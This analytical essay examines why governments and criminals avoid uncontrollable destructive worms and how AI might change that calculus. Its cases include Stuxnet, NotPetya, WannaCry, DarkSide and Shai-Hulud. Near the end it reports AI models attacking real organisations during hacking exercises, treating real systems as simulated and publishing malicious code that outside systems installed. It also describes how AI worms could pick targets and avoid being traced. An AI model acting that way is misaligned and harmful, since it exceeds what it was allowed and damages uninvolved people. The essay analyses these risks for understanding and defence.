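An exploit good enough for a destructive worm is also good for spying. Once a worm makes computers fail, defenders look for the flaw and close it, whereas a quiet spy may be able to use it for years. Halstead and Righetti add that governments tolerate espionage in practice but not destruction. Consistent with this, about 60% of the publicly attributed state operations in the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset were espionage, 28% were disruption and 11% were more serious damage.

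Using a cyberweapon also gives the victims a copy of it. A few researchers at private companies took apart Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, largely in their spare time. An AI worm that carried its own model and the software to direct it would give both to every government and criminal gang whose network it entered.

AI could make the first of these drawbacks much smaller. Intelligence services currently need skilled people to get into each important network and stay there unnoticed, so they are careful about attacks that would reveal their presence. If AI agents could easily find new flaws and maintain access to thousands of networks, an intelligence service could tolerate losing some of that access.

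A government that wants something destroyed will usually do better with bombs or missiles. These damage whatever they hit, while a software update can make a cyberweapon useless overnight. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* (2009) adds that victims can often reverse a cyberattack's direct effects quickly, and that the attacker usually needs more intelligence about the target than a bombing would require.

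The war in Ukraine fits this pattern. Russia's most consequential cyber operation of the 2022 invasion disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network. It disrupted Ukrainian military communications only until the army switched to other channels, but it also cut off customers far beyond Ukraine. Cheap attack drones have since done far more damage than Russian hackers.

But bombs have less of an advantage when the attacker doesn't care what breaks. Most drawbacks of cyberweapons come from the difficulty of hitting a particular target at a particular time. A worm meant to disrupt a whole country only needs to bring down some of its victims, and Halstead and Righetti think worms are especially useful for this kind of widespread disruption. A worm can also reach a distant rival that the attacker could not bomb without starting a war.

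Threatening to release a worm would achieve less. To make the threat credible, a government would have to reveal something about its access, which the other side could then close. Valeriano and Jensen found that cyber operations between rival states won political concessions only about 4% of the time from 2000 to 2014, usually with the help of sanctions or military threats. A government that threatened to release an uncontrollable worm would also be threatening itself.

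### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (*International Security*, 2021), Maschmeyer gives a more general account of why cyber operations disappoint the governments that order them. Hackers, like spies, secretly get into a system and turn it against its owner. They have to find a weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control and keep it until they have had the effect they want.

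Maschmeyer argues that these demands force attackers to trade off speed, intensity and control. Speed is the time from the start of development to the end of the operation. Intensity is how serious the effects are and how many machines they reach. Control includes avoiding early discovery, producing the intended effect and sparing bystanders. Other things being equal, more of one tends to mean less of the others, and an attacker can maximise two at most. Hackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. A larger attack gives more victims a chance to discover it and is more likely to hit something by accident.

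| Operation | Development time | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | 5 years | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Did damage only at the target, but spread well beyond it |
| NotPetya (June 2017) | 6 months | Disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine, by one expert's estimate | Reached 65 countries and did irreversible damage |
| Bad Rabbit (October 2017) | 12 months | Hit about 200 targets in four countries | Encrypted files reversibly and relied on victims to install a fake update |

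NotPetya and Bad Rabbit are the most useful comparison because they shared most of their code and Maschmeyer attributes both to the GRU's Sandworm unit. Bad Rabbit took twice as long to develop and had a tiny fraction of the effect, which Maschmeyer explains by the extra control over it. Maschmeyer says Bad Rabbit spread by hand because someone had to click on the fake update, but this was true only of the first infection in an organisation. The software could then spread through the local network on its own.

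Sandworm may have had little control over Bad Rabbit, though. About 65% of the victims were in Russia, whereas about 75% of NotPetya's were in Ukraine. Maschmeyer cites evidence that the hackers had already broken into their important Ukrainian targets and used the fake updates as a decoy. If so, Sandworm was willing to infect mainly Russian computers as cover. If the Russian infections were a mistake, Sandworm aimed Bad Rabbit less accurately than NotPetya. Neither reading suggests that Sandworm had learned from NotPetya to keep such software out of Russia.

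Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objected that Maschmeyer's low estimate of the usefulness of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that such operations become less effective, and so less attractive, as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A Lawfare review of Maschmeyer's later book agreed with much of this, and noted that cyber operations can carry a higher risk of escalation than older kinds of subversion. The evidence is narrow, however, because Maschmeyer tested the theory on five operations, all against Ukraine and four of them by Sandworm.

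Even so, the trilemma helps explain who would want an uncontrollable weapon. A state that gives up control can have both speed and intensity, as Russia did with NotPetya. Most governments have little use for that combination because they want a particular result from a particular opponent. NotPetya hurt Ukraine's economy, but Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, which Russia wanted to prevent. An uncontrollable weapon makes more sense for a government that wants damage for its own sake.

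### How Stuxnet's makers limited it

Stuxnet made the opposite trade-off in the trilemma, with intensity and control but very little speed. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to the United States and Israel. The software alone cost between a few million and tens of millions of dollars. They also cite the head of the CIA at the time, who estimated that the whole operation, including human spies and tests on mock centrifuges, cost $1 billion to $2 billion.

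The centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, were not connected to the internet, so nobody could steer the Stuxnet worm once it was inside. Its makers had to decide beforehand what it would attack and write that into the code. Stuxnet checked the equipment around it and activated its payload only where that equipment matched the plant's. People later found copies in Iran, Indonesia, India and the United States, but the only destruction was at Natanz. By these standards, Stuxnet was a discriminating weapon even though it escaped.

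The worm's makers had a practical reason for taking such care. Breaking a few centrifuges once would hardly have slowed Iran's programme, so the worm had to keep breaking them unnoticed, and damage anywhere else would have given it away. Even its harmless spread eventually led a Belarusian antivirus company to discover it in June 2010.

States with less interest in international rules have also limited their attacks to chosen targets. In 2012, a wiper called Shamoon erased data from more than 30,000 machines at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Zero Day's *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* attributes the attack to Iran. Shamoon stayed inside Aramco because it spread through the company's shared drives. North Korean hackers spent months exploring Sony Pictures' network before they wiped its computers in 2014, and that damage stayed within Sony too.

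These methods may not work for an AI worm. Stuxnet's checks were fixed code that the rest of the program could not rewrite. An AI worm that changes its own code, as the Toronto worm did, could remove its checks. A state would also have to write the checks without knowing which methods the worm would later use.

### Published principles and actual conduct

Some governments have publicly promised to keep this kind of control. In April 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, published principles that commit it to keeping its operations accountable, precise and calibrated. An uncontrollable weapon would almost by definition break them. Outsiders can't check how well the force follows its principles, because it discloses almost nothing about individual operations. Nobody has publicly traced a runaway worm to Britain, but that is probably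 also true of many countries that have published no principles.

American doctrine likewise requires military cyberattacks to follow the law of war. Stuxnet's design is consistent with that requirement, but its makers would have designed it much the same way just to keep it secret.

Russia's record shows how little an international commitment can restrain a state. In July 2015, experts from 20 governments, including Russia's, agreed at the United Nations on voluntary norms, including that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of their legal obligations. That December, Russia's Sandworm hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid and cut off electricity to more than 230,000 people (ThaiCERT, *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware*, 2026).

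### Russia's wipers since 2022

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine gave Russia a much stronger motive for destruction than it had in 2017. On 23 February 2022, hours before Russian troops crossed the border, a wiper known as HermeticWiper began to destroy data on Ukrainian computers. The Slovak security company ESET (2022) found it on hundreds of systems in at least five organisations. A worm that ESET called HermeticWizard spread the wiper from machine to machine, but only across local networks. ESET could not then link the attack to any known group, although its timing strongly suggests that Russia was responsible.

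If Russia was responsible for HermeticWizard, it is a small exception to the claim that Russia has released no worm since NotPetya. HermeticWizard was only one of several tools that Russia or its suspected hackers have used to destroy data since then.

| Date | Wiper | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2022 | HermeticWiper, partly spread by HermeticWizard | At least five Ukrainian organisations, and systems in two neighbouring countries |
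| 24 February 2022 | IsaacWiper | A Ukrainian government network |
| April 2025 | Zerolot and Sting | A Ukrainian university |
| Later in 2025 | Several others | Ukrainian organisations, including grain and energy firms |
| December 2025 | DynoWiper | Energy facilities in Poland |

The attackers don't seem to have depended on self-spreading software even in 2022. Zero Day reported that they may have distributed HermeticWiper from inside networks they had already breached, in some cases through a feature that administrators use to manage many computers at once.

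HermeticWizard may have stayed within local networks because its makers had weaker tools, not because they wanted to contain it. NotPetya also spread only within networks, and it still reached Maersk. The big difference was in how well the two worms spread. NotPetya used leaked NSA exploits, but by 2022, when HermeticWizard appeared, many more computers had been patched against them, and nobody had leaked replacements of the same quality.

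Other signs also suggest that Russia lacked the means to do more. A day after the first IsaacWiper attack, the hackers deployed a new version that recorded its own errors, which ESET thinks may mean they had failed to wipe some machines. Sandworm had made basic mistakes before. Maschmeyer reports that when it attacked a substation near Kyiv in 2016, its hackers entered the wrong addresses for some of the equipment, and engineers restored power within 75 minutes.

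Russia was probably not short of destructive software. Cattler and Black wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Russian units used more of it on the day of the invasion than the rest of the world's cyberpowers combined typically use in a year. The units did not have enough people to prepare tailored attacks week after week. A worm would have been one way around that shortage, so it is more significant that Russia did not release a larger one.

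Other priorities could explain that choice. In February 2022 the Russian government expected to be running Ukraine within days or weeks, so it had some reason to leave the country's networks working. Once the war dragged on, it had missiles and drones for destruction, and its hackers could be more useful as spies. The 2025 attackers seem to have settled into choosing targets one at a time. The Record, citing ESET, reported that a second group of hackers allegedly broke into networks and passed the access to Sandworm. According to SecurityWeek, even the targets Russian groups chose outside Ukraine seemed connected to the war.

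The attack on Poland, a NATO member, in late December 2025 is the best evidence that fear of retaliation does not entirely keep Russia from destructive cyberattacks. According to ThaiCERT, Polish authorities said the attackers had targeted two thermal power plants and systems for managing electricity. In its *January 2026 APT Group Trends Report* (2026), the South Korean security company AhnLab reported 30 or more targets, including wind and solar plants, and direct damage to control equipment.

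In Channel Post MEA's *ESET Identifies New Data‑Wiping Malware ‘DynoWiper’ Targeting Polish Energy Company*, ESET attributed DynoWiper to Sandworm with medium confidence. ESET's software blocked the wiper at one company. Almost all the other destructive attacks that ESET linked to Sandworm in 2025 were in Ukraine.

If the attribution is right, Russia was willing to damage a NATO member's energy supply in midwinter, but it still chose specific targets. This fits a preference for aimed attacks better than a general reluctance to destroy things. A lack of good exploits probably explains much of what happened in 2022, and a preference for other methods explains more of what came later. Restraint about worms may also have played a part, but the record can be explained without it.

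By 2026, state hackers were using AI more widely without letting it choose targets. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) found AI in more stages of the intrusions it observed in the first half of the year, and described China-aligned groups using it to refine exploits and build malware. Hackers can do both before an attack begins, while people still choose the targets.

### When the balance could tip

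States have good reasons to want AI agents that could carry out whole operations. Preparation takes most of the time in a cyberattack, and agents could do it continuously, with thousands of copies working at once. A government could then attack at short notice instead of after months of work. Agents that seldom contact their operators would also be harder to detect and trace. But the operators would have less control over them, because an operator can't correct an agent that never reports back.

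Even so, autonomous agents alone would not make a worldwide worm attractive. A government that feared escalation could use them to spy more and commit sabotage more often, while keeping each attack below the level that might provoke a rival to respond with force. But more operations would mean more chances for an accident, and the usual reasons for caution are weaker in some circumstances.

| Circumstance | Precedent for a destructive or runaway worm |
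|---|---|
| Open war | Partial: NotPetya and probably HermeticWizard, both aimed at Ukraine |
| A regime facing defeat | None |
| Few networks of one's own to lose | Yes: North Korea's WannaCry |
| Contractors under weak supervision | None, though contractors have abused their position in other ways |
| Escape during testing | Partial: the Morris worm |

**Open war** removes most of the diplomatic reasons for two enemies to spare each other's networks. But a worm could still damage the attacker's own computers and offend neutral countries and allies. The attacker could also use bombs and missiles in a war, so a worm would be most tempting against an enemy that those weapons could not easily reach. We can learn little from either precedent about a war between two of the largest cyber powers, because there hasn't been one. In such a war, both sides would have far more to lose from a worm than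 Russia did in 2017.

A **regime facing defeat** has less reason to fear sanctions or a damaged economy, because it may not be around to suffer them. Such governments have sometimes destroyed things out of spite, as when retreating Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991. But Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the American-led coalition, probably in part because Saddam Hussein still hoped to survive and feared the response. A leader without that hope would be more dangerous. Burning the wells took many soldiers, any of whom could have refused, whereas releasing a finished worm might take only a few people.

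North Korea is the clearest case of a state with **few networks of its own to lose**. Halstead and Righetti consider it the most worrying state at its level of capability for this reason, and because it has already released a destructive worm. But a worm could still harm its interests abroad. It could easily hit companies in China, which gives North Korea substantial aid and accounts for most of its trade. North Korea also stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which it could not have done if the exchanges it robbed had stopped working. A larger state could try to reduce its exposure by preparing to cut itself off from the global internet, as Russia has done under a 2019 law. That would help only if it disconnected before the worm got in, and disconnecting might warn its enemies.

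Using **contractors** lets a government deny responsibility for an attack, but it also puts people the government supervises less closely in charge of its weapons. Members of APT41, a Chinese contractor group that hacks for the state, have used ransomware against video game companies for their own profit. Customers of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, have used its products against journalists and activists. Neither case involved a runaway worm, but both show that tools or skills developed for a government can be used for purposes it never approved. A contractor paid for results might also skimp on safeguards an intelligence agency would demand, and the agency might not find out until after the weapon's release.

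The reasons for restraint can't prevent an **escape during testing**, because nobody decides to attack. The Morris worm is only a loose precedent, since its author released it deliberately and meant it to be harmless. To test whether an AI agent can survive inside a defended network, its developers would have to give it realistic defences to beat and perhaps a copy of its own model to install elsewhere. If the agent then got out through a flaw in the test environment, it would already have what it needed to keep going. The agency responsible would be reluctant to warn anyone, because a warning would reveal the weapon, and other countries could lose the days in which the escaped agent was easiest to contain.

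## Why do attackers who want money prefer control?

Some criminals do use worms to make money. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023, and money was clearly the motive for four of them and possibly for two more. Only one of those six, WannaCry, damaged its victims' data. The others sent spam, stole card details or built botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that someone can direct or rent out.

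Halstead and Righetti found no case of a criminal gang releasing a worm designed to infect and damage as many systems as possible, although some gangs very likely had the skill to do so between 1998 and 2008. A gang needs to get paid, which is much easier if it knows who its victims are and can undo the damage.

### What a ransom depends on

Ransomware locks a victim's files, and the gang behind it sells the key, so the victim has to be able to pay. Gangs that look for rich victims call this "big game hunting", a term KrebsOnSecurity (2021), a news site about computer crime, quotes from the security company Flashpoint. A worm that can't tell rich victims from poor ones will lock the files of schools, small shops and families along with those of the few companies that could afford a large ransom.

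A ransomware gang also has to be able to restore the files of victims who pay, so it needs the right key for each victim and a way of knowing who has paid. If word gets around that paying doesn't bring the files back, later victims have no reason to pay. NotPetya's creators could ignore this because they weren't after money. An AI worm that rewrote its own code, as the Toronto worm did, might break the part that handles the keys, and its owner might find out only when paying victims complained.

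Most large ransoms result from bargaining, sometimes over weeks. Halstead and Righetti count the need to bargain as a disadvantage of using a worm, since a gang of ten people can haggle with a few companies at a time but not with 100,000 computer owners.

The attackers then have to launder the money, and every bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed the payments made to one gang, DarkSide, and found that 18% went to a small group of exchanges and 4% to Hydra, a Russian-language black market (The Hacker News, 2021). Gangs also use mixing services, which pool many customers' coins to hide where they came from. These businesses tolerate some dirty money, but they would take a much bigger risk by handling coins from a worm that had closed hospitals in dozens of countries. The worm might also hit the exchanges themselves.

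Finally, the gang needs the police to leave it alone. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who attack foreigners, so the hackers try to avoid Russian victims. KrebsOnSecurity noted in May 2021 that nearly all ransomware will not install on a computer set up with a Russian or Ukrainian keyboard. That protects a gang fairly well when it picks its victims by hand, but it would protect the owner of a worm less well. The worm could still hit a Russian company's computers abroad, which may have German or English keyboards, or shut down a foreign supplier the company depends on. Moscow might then stop tolerating the gang, and foreign governments would be pressing Moscow to act anyway.

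### The economics of attacking everyone

Before ransomware was a large business, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley divided attacks into two kinds in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, while a targeted attack takes some effort for each victim. Threatpost's report on Herley's talk, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, explained that sending ten million fraudulent emails costs hardly more than sending five million. But researching five million more people for a personal approach would cost a great deal.

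Herley stated this as a condition in a later article, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, an attack is scalable when C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N). The cost of a targeted attack grows in proportion to N. Either kind makes money only if the average gain per attack, counting failures, is greater than the average cost. That cost includes finding victims and turning access to their computers into cash.

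A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so each victim has to be worth far more than average, and the attacker has to be able to spot such victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking individually, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. They must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. Herley thought this was so hard that most people would never experience a targeted attack, however careless they were.

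Ransomware gangs got around the problem by attacking companies. A company's revenue is often public, and its files are worth more to the company than to any buyer, so the gang doesn't have to find a market for them.

Worms scale about as well as any attack can, but Herley explains in his second article why they earn less than one might expect. An attack that reaches millions of people is very visible, which alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals. Access to hijacked computers is also hard to sell. Herley reported that criminals paid about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in rich countries. A botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

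Ten million computers at those prices would fetch between $1 million and $1.8 million, assuming that anyone wanted to buy so many.

### Conficker, the botnet that hardly anyone used

The Conficker worm gave its author control of about ten million computers, which the author could have sold. It appeared in November 2008 and used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed only weeks earlier. A year later it was on between five and thirteen million machines, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report funded by the US government. Conficker carried no destructive payload. It waited for instructions from its author, who could have sent almost any.

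The author sent very little to the infected machines. In April 2009 some of them downloaded a spam program and fake antivirus software, which frightens people into paying for protection they don't need. The version of the worm that installed these programs was set to remove itself on 3 May, so the author may have been renting the machines to another gang.

The journalist Mark Bowden later explained why so little had happened. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) says that he had obtained an article from a US government journal with a very small readership. The article made a strong case that the worm's creators were Ukrainian criminals who wanted a platform for theft. The worm spread much further than they had wanted and became, in Bowden's words, "too hot to use". Halstead and Righetti accept this account.

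Alternatively, Conficker's author may have been willing to use the infected machines but lost control of them. Security companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's address system formed the Conficker Working Group to cut the worm off from its author. Each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 web addresses a day, and the group registered or blocked those addresses first. When the author raised the number to 50,000 a day, the group blocked most of those too.

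But the author could still update many machines, because a newer version of the worm could pass updates directly from one infected machine to another. Roughly a million machines had that version in April 2009, enough for a large botnet, yet its owner used it for less than four weeks of petty fraud. This fits Bowden's explanation better than it fits a simple loss of control.

Rodney Joffe, a director of the Working Group, disagreed in The Register's *Conficker's 6m strong botnet confounds security probes* (2010). He dismissed the idea that fear of the police kept the botnet idle, and thought the authors were doing business with other gangs. They may have been selling parts of the botnet quietly, since nobody could break the encryption on its communications. A 2011 NPR report, carried by LAist, supports this. It described Ukraine's recent arrest of people who had leased some of the infected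 computers and used them to steal millions of dollars.

"Too hot to use" is therefore a little too strong. Criminals made money from small pieces of Conficker, but apparently nobody found a safe way to use all of it. On either explanation, the problem was its size. The Working Group asked more than 100 countries to help block it, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information about its author (Chapman, 2011, *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*), which they would hardly have done for an ordinary botnet.

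### DarkSide and the pipeline

A single well-chosen victim can also bring too much attention. DarkSide, a group that appeared in August 2020, supplied ransomware to approved partners called affiliates, who broke into companies and kept most of the ransom. It told affiliates to attack only large companies and to leave hospitals, schools, funeral homes, charities and public bodies alone. KrebsOnSecurity reported that Elliptic found 47 victims had paid the group $90 million in total, or about $1.9 million each.

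In May 2021 an affiliate attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel from Texas to the north-eastern United States. The ransomware reached only the company's business network, but Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. It stayed shut for about a week, and filling stations ran out of petrol. Colonial paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million.

What its affiliate had done seems to have alarmed DarkSide. "Our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society," it announced (Fortune, 2021), and it promised to check its partners' targets in future. Four days later, the group said it had lost its servers and money, and closed. In June the US government announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins Colonial had paid (U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Seizes $2.3 Million in Cryptocurrency*), almost exactly the affiliate's 85% share.

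The trouble spread to other gangs. Several criminal forums banned ransomware business, and BitMix, a mixing service that DarkSide and two other groups used, reportedly stopped working (KrebsOnSecurity's *DarkSide Ransomware Gang Quits After Servers, Bitcoin Stash Seized* (2021)). In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a gang that may have shared some leaders with DarkSide, and an American official said one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Halstead and Righetti therefore go slightly too far when they say Russia arrested the DarkSide group after the attack caused a diplomatic incident. Even so, Russia very rarely arrests such people at America's request.

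The punishment was limited. The seized bitcoins were worth $2.3 million by June, a small part of the $90 million, and security researchers expected the gangs to return under new names. A group called BlackMatter soon appeared and said that it, too, would avoid certain industries. Those who stayed in the business had apparently decided to choose their victims more carefully. DarkSide got into this much trouble over one company whose pipeline it never touched. A worm's owner could expect many such incidents in the same week and couldn't promise to prevent more.

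### WannaCry and North Korea's larger thefts

North Korea has less to fear from the police, so it is a better test of whether a worm can make money. Its WannaCry worm infected about 230,000 machines in May 2017 and demanded $300 in bitcoin from each. The worm's bitcoin addresses received about $250,000, or roughly $1.10 per machine. If each payment was $300, that is about 830 payments, or one for every 275 machines. It's unclear whether North Korea spent any of the money.

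Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm did about $1 billion of damage, which is about $4,000 for every dollar it brought in.

Part of the reason was that WannaCry was badly made. It was meant to give each victim a separate bitcoin address, but because of a bug nearly everyone saw one of the same three. The attackers therefore had no reliable way to tell who had paid, and word soon spread that paying was pointless. The accidental kill switch also cut the attack short.

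Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who found the kill switch, has suggested that the worm got out before it was ready, which may explain the mistakes. Researchers had found an early version in February 2017 that could lock files but couldn't spread. The exploit that let it spread became public on 14 April, and the attack began on 12 May. An accidental release would explain the unfinished payment system, but so would four weeks of hurried work by people who wanted to strike before more computers were patched. Nobody outside North Korea is likely to know which it was. If Hutchins is right, an attacker can prefer control and still lose it, and the worm's income is weaker evidence of what a finished version could have earned.

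A better version would have earned more, but probably not much more. If victims had paid $300 for one machine in ten, the total would have been $6.9 million. Four average DarkSide victims together paid more than that.

North Korea has done far better by choosing its victims. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026).

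| Attack | Victims | Amount taken |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry (2017) | About 230,000 machines | $250,000 |
| DarkSide (2020–21) | 47 companies that paid | $90 million |
| Bangladesh's central bank (2016) | 1 | $81 million |
| Bybit (2025) | 1 | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Binance (October 2026) | 1 | About $6.3 billion |

American authorities attribute all of these except DarkSide's to North Korea. The Bybit theft brought in about 6,000 times as much as WannaCry. Bybit is also a cryptocurrency exchange, and the hackers reached it through a company whose software it used to approve transfers. They planted code there that did nothing until Bybit made a transfer, and the company's other customers were unaffected. A worm could have infected the others too, and one of them might have raised the alarm before Bybit moved any money.

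The theft from Binance also depended on patience. Futurism reported in November 2026 that, according to Binance's investigation, months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of the company's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps needed no AI.

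The comparison somewhat overstates the returns from targeted attacks, because the table leaves out failed ones. Stolen cryptocurrency is also hard to convert to cash, and Halstead and Righetti say it is unclear how much of the Bybit money North Korea will be able to keep. But one theft that large would cover the cost of a very large number of failed attacks. North Korea has not released another worm like WannaCry since 2017. It may have lacked a good enough exploit, but it has also had little financial reason to look for one.

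### Could AI make a ransomware worm pay?

Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security, a company that finds leaked passwords, built most of a prototype AI worm and then decided not to finish it. In *This is how you build an AI Ransomware Worm*, Ayrey wrote that the financial incentives make such a weapon "inevitable". Ayrey says NotPetya made its creators tens of millions of dollars in ransoms, and argues that AI would make a similar worm more infectious. Because worms grow exponentially, Ayrey reasons, even a small improvement could be worth hundreds of millions.

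Ayrey's starting figure is too high by a factor of more than a thousand. Every NotPetya victim was told to pay into the same bitcoin address, which received about four bitcoins, then worth roughly $10,000, according to the public ledger. The figure was never plausible, because at $300 each, even $20 million would have taken about 67,000 payments, or one for every ten machines infected. Victims also learned within hours that they couldn't get their files back, because the email provider had closed the attackers' account.

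A worm that earns about a dollar per machine, as WannaCry did, has to infect 100 million machines to make $100 million. It could in theory spread to that many through exponential growth, but the police and every large security company would be looking for its owner long before then.

A better argument for the AI worm, which doesn't depend on NotPetya, is that it could read an infected company's accounts and set the ransom according to what the company could afford. Earlier worms couldn't do this, although they too ran on their victims' computers, which lets hackers attack "at virtually no cost", as the University of Toronto put it. Herley's targeted attacker has to pick out the valuable victims from outside, whereas an AI worm could infect everyone first and sort them afterwards.

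AI could also do the bargaining. Researchers at New York University built an AI program that ran a whole ransomware attack in the laboratory and wrote personalised ransom notes, according to OODA Loop's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. Security analysts who came across it mistook it for real malware (NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*). A program like this could negotiate with thousands of victims at once, in any language and at any hour, which would remove much of the cost that Halstead and Righetti describe.

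In July 2021, the REvil gang broke into software made by the American company Kaseya and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses at once. It offered a single key for all of them for $70 million, which would have spared it from negotiating with each business separately. Within two weeks, after President Biden had pressed Vladimir Putin to act, REvil's websites went offline. Nobody is known to have paid the $70 million. An AI negotiator might have collected more from individual victims in those two weeks, but the attack would still have been a diplomatic incident.

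AI also reduces the work needed for targeted attacks, and this may matter more. OODA Loop reports that criminals have already used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal health, financial and government data and demand ransoms of more than $500,000. They picked organisations that could pay, and AI did much of the work that would once have needed a team. Herley's distinction between scalable and targeted attacks depends on each extra victim requiring human effort. If AI agents can research, break into and negotiate with a thousand companies separately, targeted attacks become scalable, and a gang can attack many victims while still controlling who they are.

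A sensible criminal with good AI would probably still not release an uncontrollable worm. DarkSide, for example, had a brand to protect and expected to be in business the following year. But someone working alone, with no reputation and little idea of how hard it is to launder money, might see only the hundreds of millions that Ayrey describes. The worm could do just as much harm even if that person had misjudged the profits.

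### Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords

Since 2025, criminals have released worms that they control only loosely. One of them, Shai-Hulud, appeared in September 2025 in npm, a public library of code that programmers reuse. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and posted them on a public web page. If it found a key to the programmer's own npm account, it infected the packages that person published, which spread it to the people who used them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the worm had compromised more than 500 packages.

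A second version followed in November and exposed secrets from more than 25,000 code repositories. If it could not find the keys it needed to steal data or spread further, it tried to delete everything in the user's home folder. No one seems to have published how many people lost files this way. Deleting files earned the attackers nothing and alerted programmers who might otherwise not have noticed that something was wrong.

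At least one theft shows how a worm like this can pay. In December 2025 thieves took about $8.5 million from users of Trust Wallet, a program for storing cryptocurrency. That was more than 30 times what WannaCry brought in. The company said that the November outbreak had exposed the keys to its source code and to the account it used to publish its browser extension. The thieves used those keys to publish a version of the extension that stole from customers. The worm had spread blindly, but people chose which target to rob with the access it gave them.

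Whoever wrote Shai-Hulud also gave up control by having the worm post the stolen keys in public. Any criminal could use them, so the Trust Wallet thieves were not necessarily the people who wrote the worm. Its authors also couldn't protect the worm once it was out, because it depended on npm and on GitHub, the service where it posted the stolen data, and both companies could delete its copies. The worm was hard for its authors to recall, but other people could stop it much more easily than they could stop a worm that ran its own AI model on its victims' machines.

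In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP released a successor, CanisterWorm, which also spread through stolen npm keys. It took its instructions from a blockchain service, so that no single company could easily cut it off from its owners. The group was known for theft and extortion, but it also began using code that wiped machines set to Iran's time zone or language. It is unclear how much data this destroyed.

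In these cases, criminals accepted less control over where a worm went, provided that it mostly stole. A stolen password does no visible harm until somebody uses it, and a thief can take thousands and use only the valuable ones, whereas victims everywhere notice wiped or locked files at once. TeamPCP is the most worrying of the groups because its wiper had nothing to do with getting paid, though even the wiper checked where it was running before it destroyed anything.

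## Does AI make a self-spreading weapon easier or harder to control and trace?

Attackers who hold back from releasing a destructive worm mostly expect it to hit machines they want to spare and to be traced to them. AI could weaken both expectations. A worm that can read might distinguish a hospital's computers from an army base's, and a worm that never contacts its owner leaves investigators less evidence to follow. But AI models still make serious mistakes about where they are, and an attacker who cuts contact with a worm to stay hidden can no longer call it back.

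### What an AI worm could recognise

Older malware checks its location only crudely, such as by looking at the keyboard setting or time zone. An AI worm could read the invoices and email on a machine to work out who owned it, then leave the machine alone if the owner wasn't a target. It could also judge when its task was done, for example once a particular railway's booking system had failed, and shut itself down without waiting for an order.

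The same ability would help the weapon spread. Heinemeyer imagines a worm that reads a company's email to identify its suppliers, then exploits the trust between them to break into the next company. Supply chains cross borders, so a worm that travelled this way would keep spreading outside the country its owner meant to attack.

A worm that recognised every hospital could still disrupt some of them by hitting their suppliers. NotPetya knocked out transcription services that hospitals bought from the software company Nuance. Nuance would have looked like an ordinary software company to a worm programmed to spare hospitals, with perhaps nothing to show that doctors relied on it for their notes.

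### How models have picked the wrong target

The best evidence on how well AI models choose targets comes from accidents. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic studied three of the incidents closely, and the models went wrong in different ways:

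- Claude Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise anyway, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched that of its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet around it was real, and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It later noticed the mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the episode from the same point, the model usually carried on attacking.
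- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Fifteen outside systems installed the code.

Models have made similar mistakes in other tests. According to the technology site Noqta, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared a name with its fictional target. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a UK AISI paper on another case, in which an agent settled on "a mistaken target" after a keyword search.

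Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence less accurately during the incident than it was able to. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. Once it had committed to a plan, it tended to interpret new evidence in whatever way let the plan continue.

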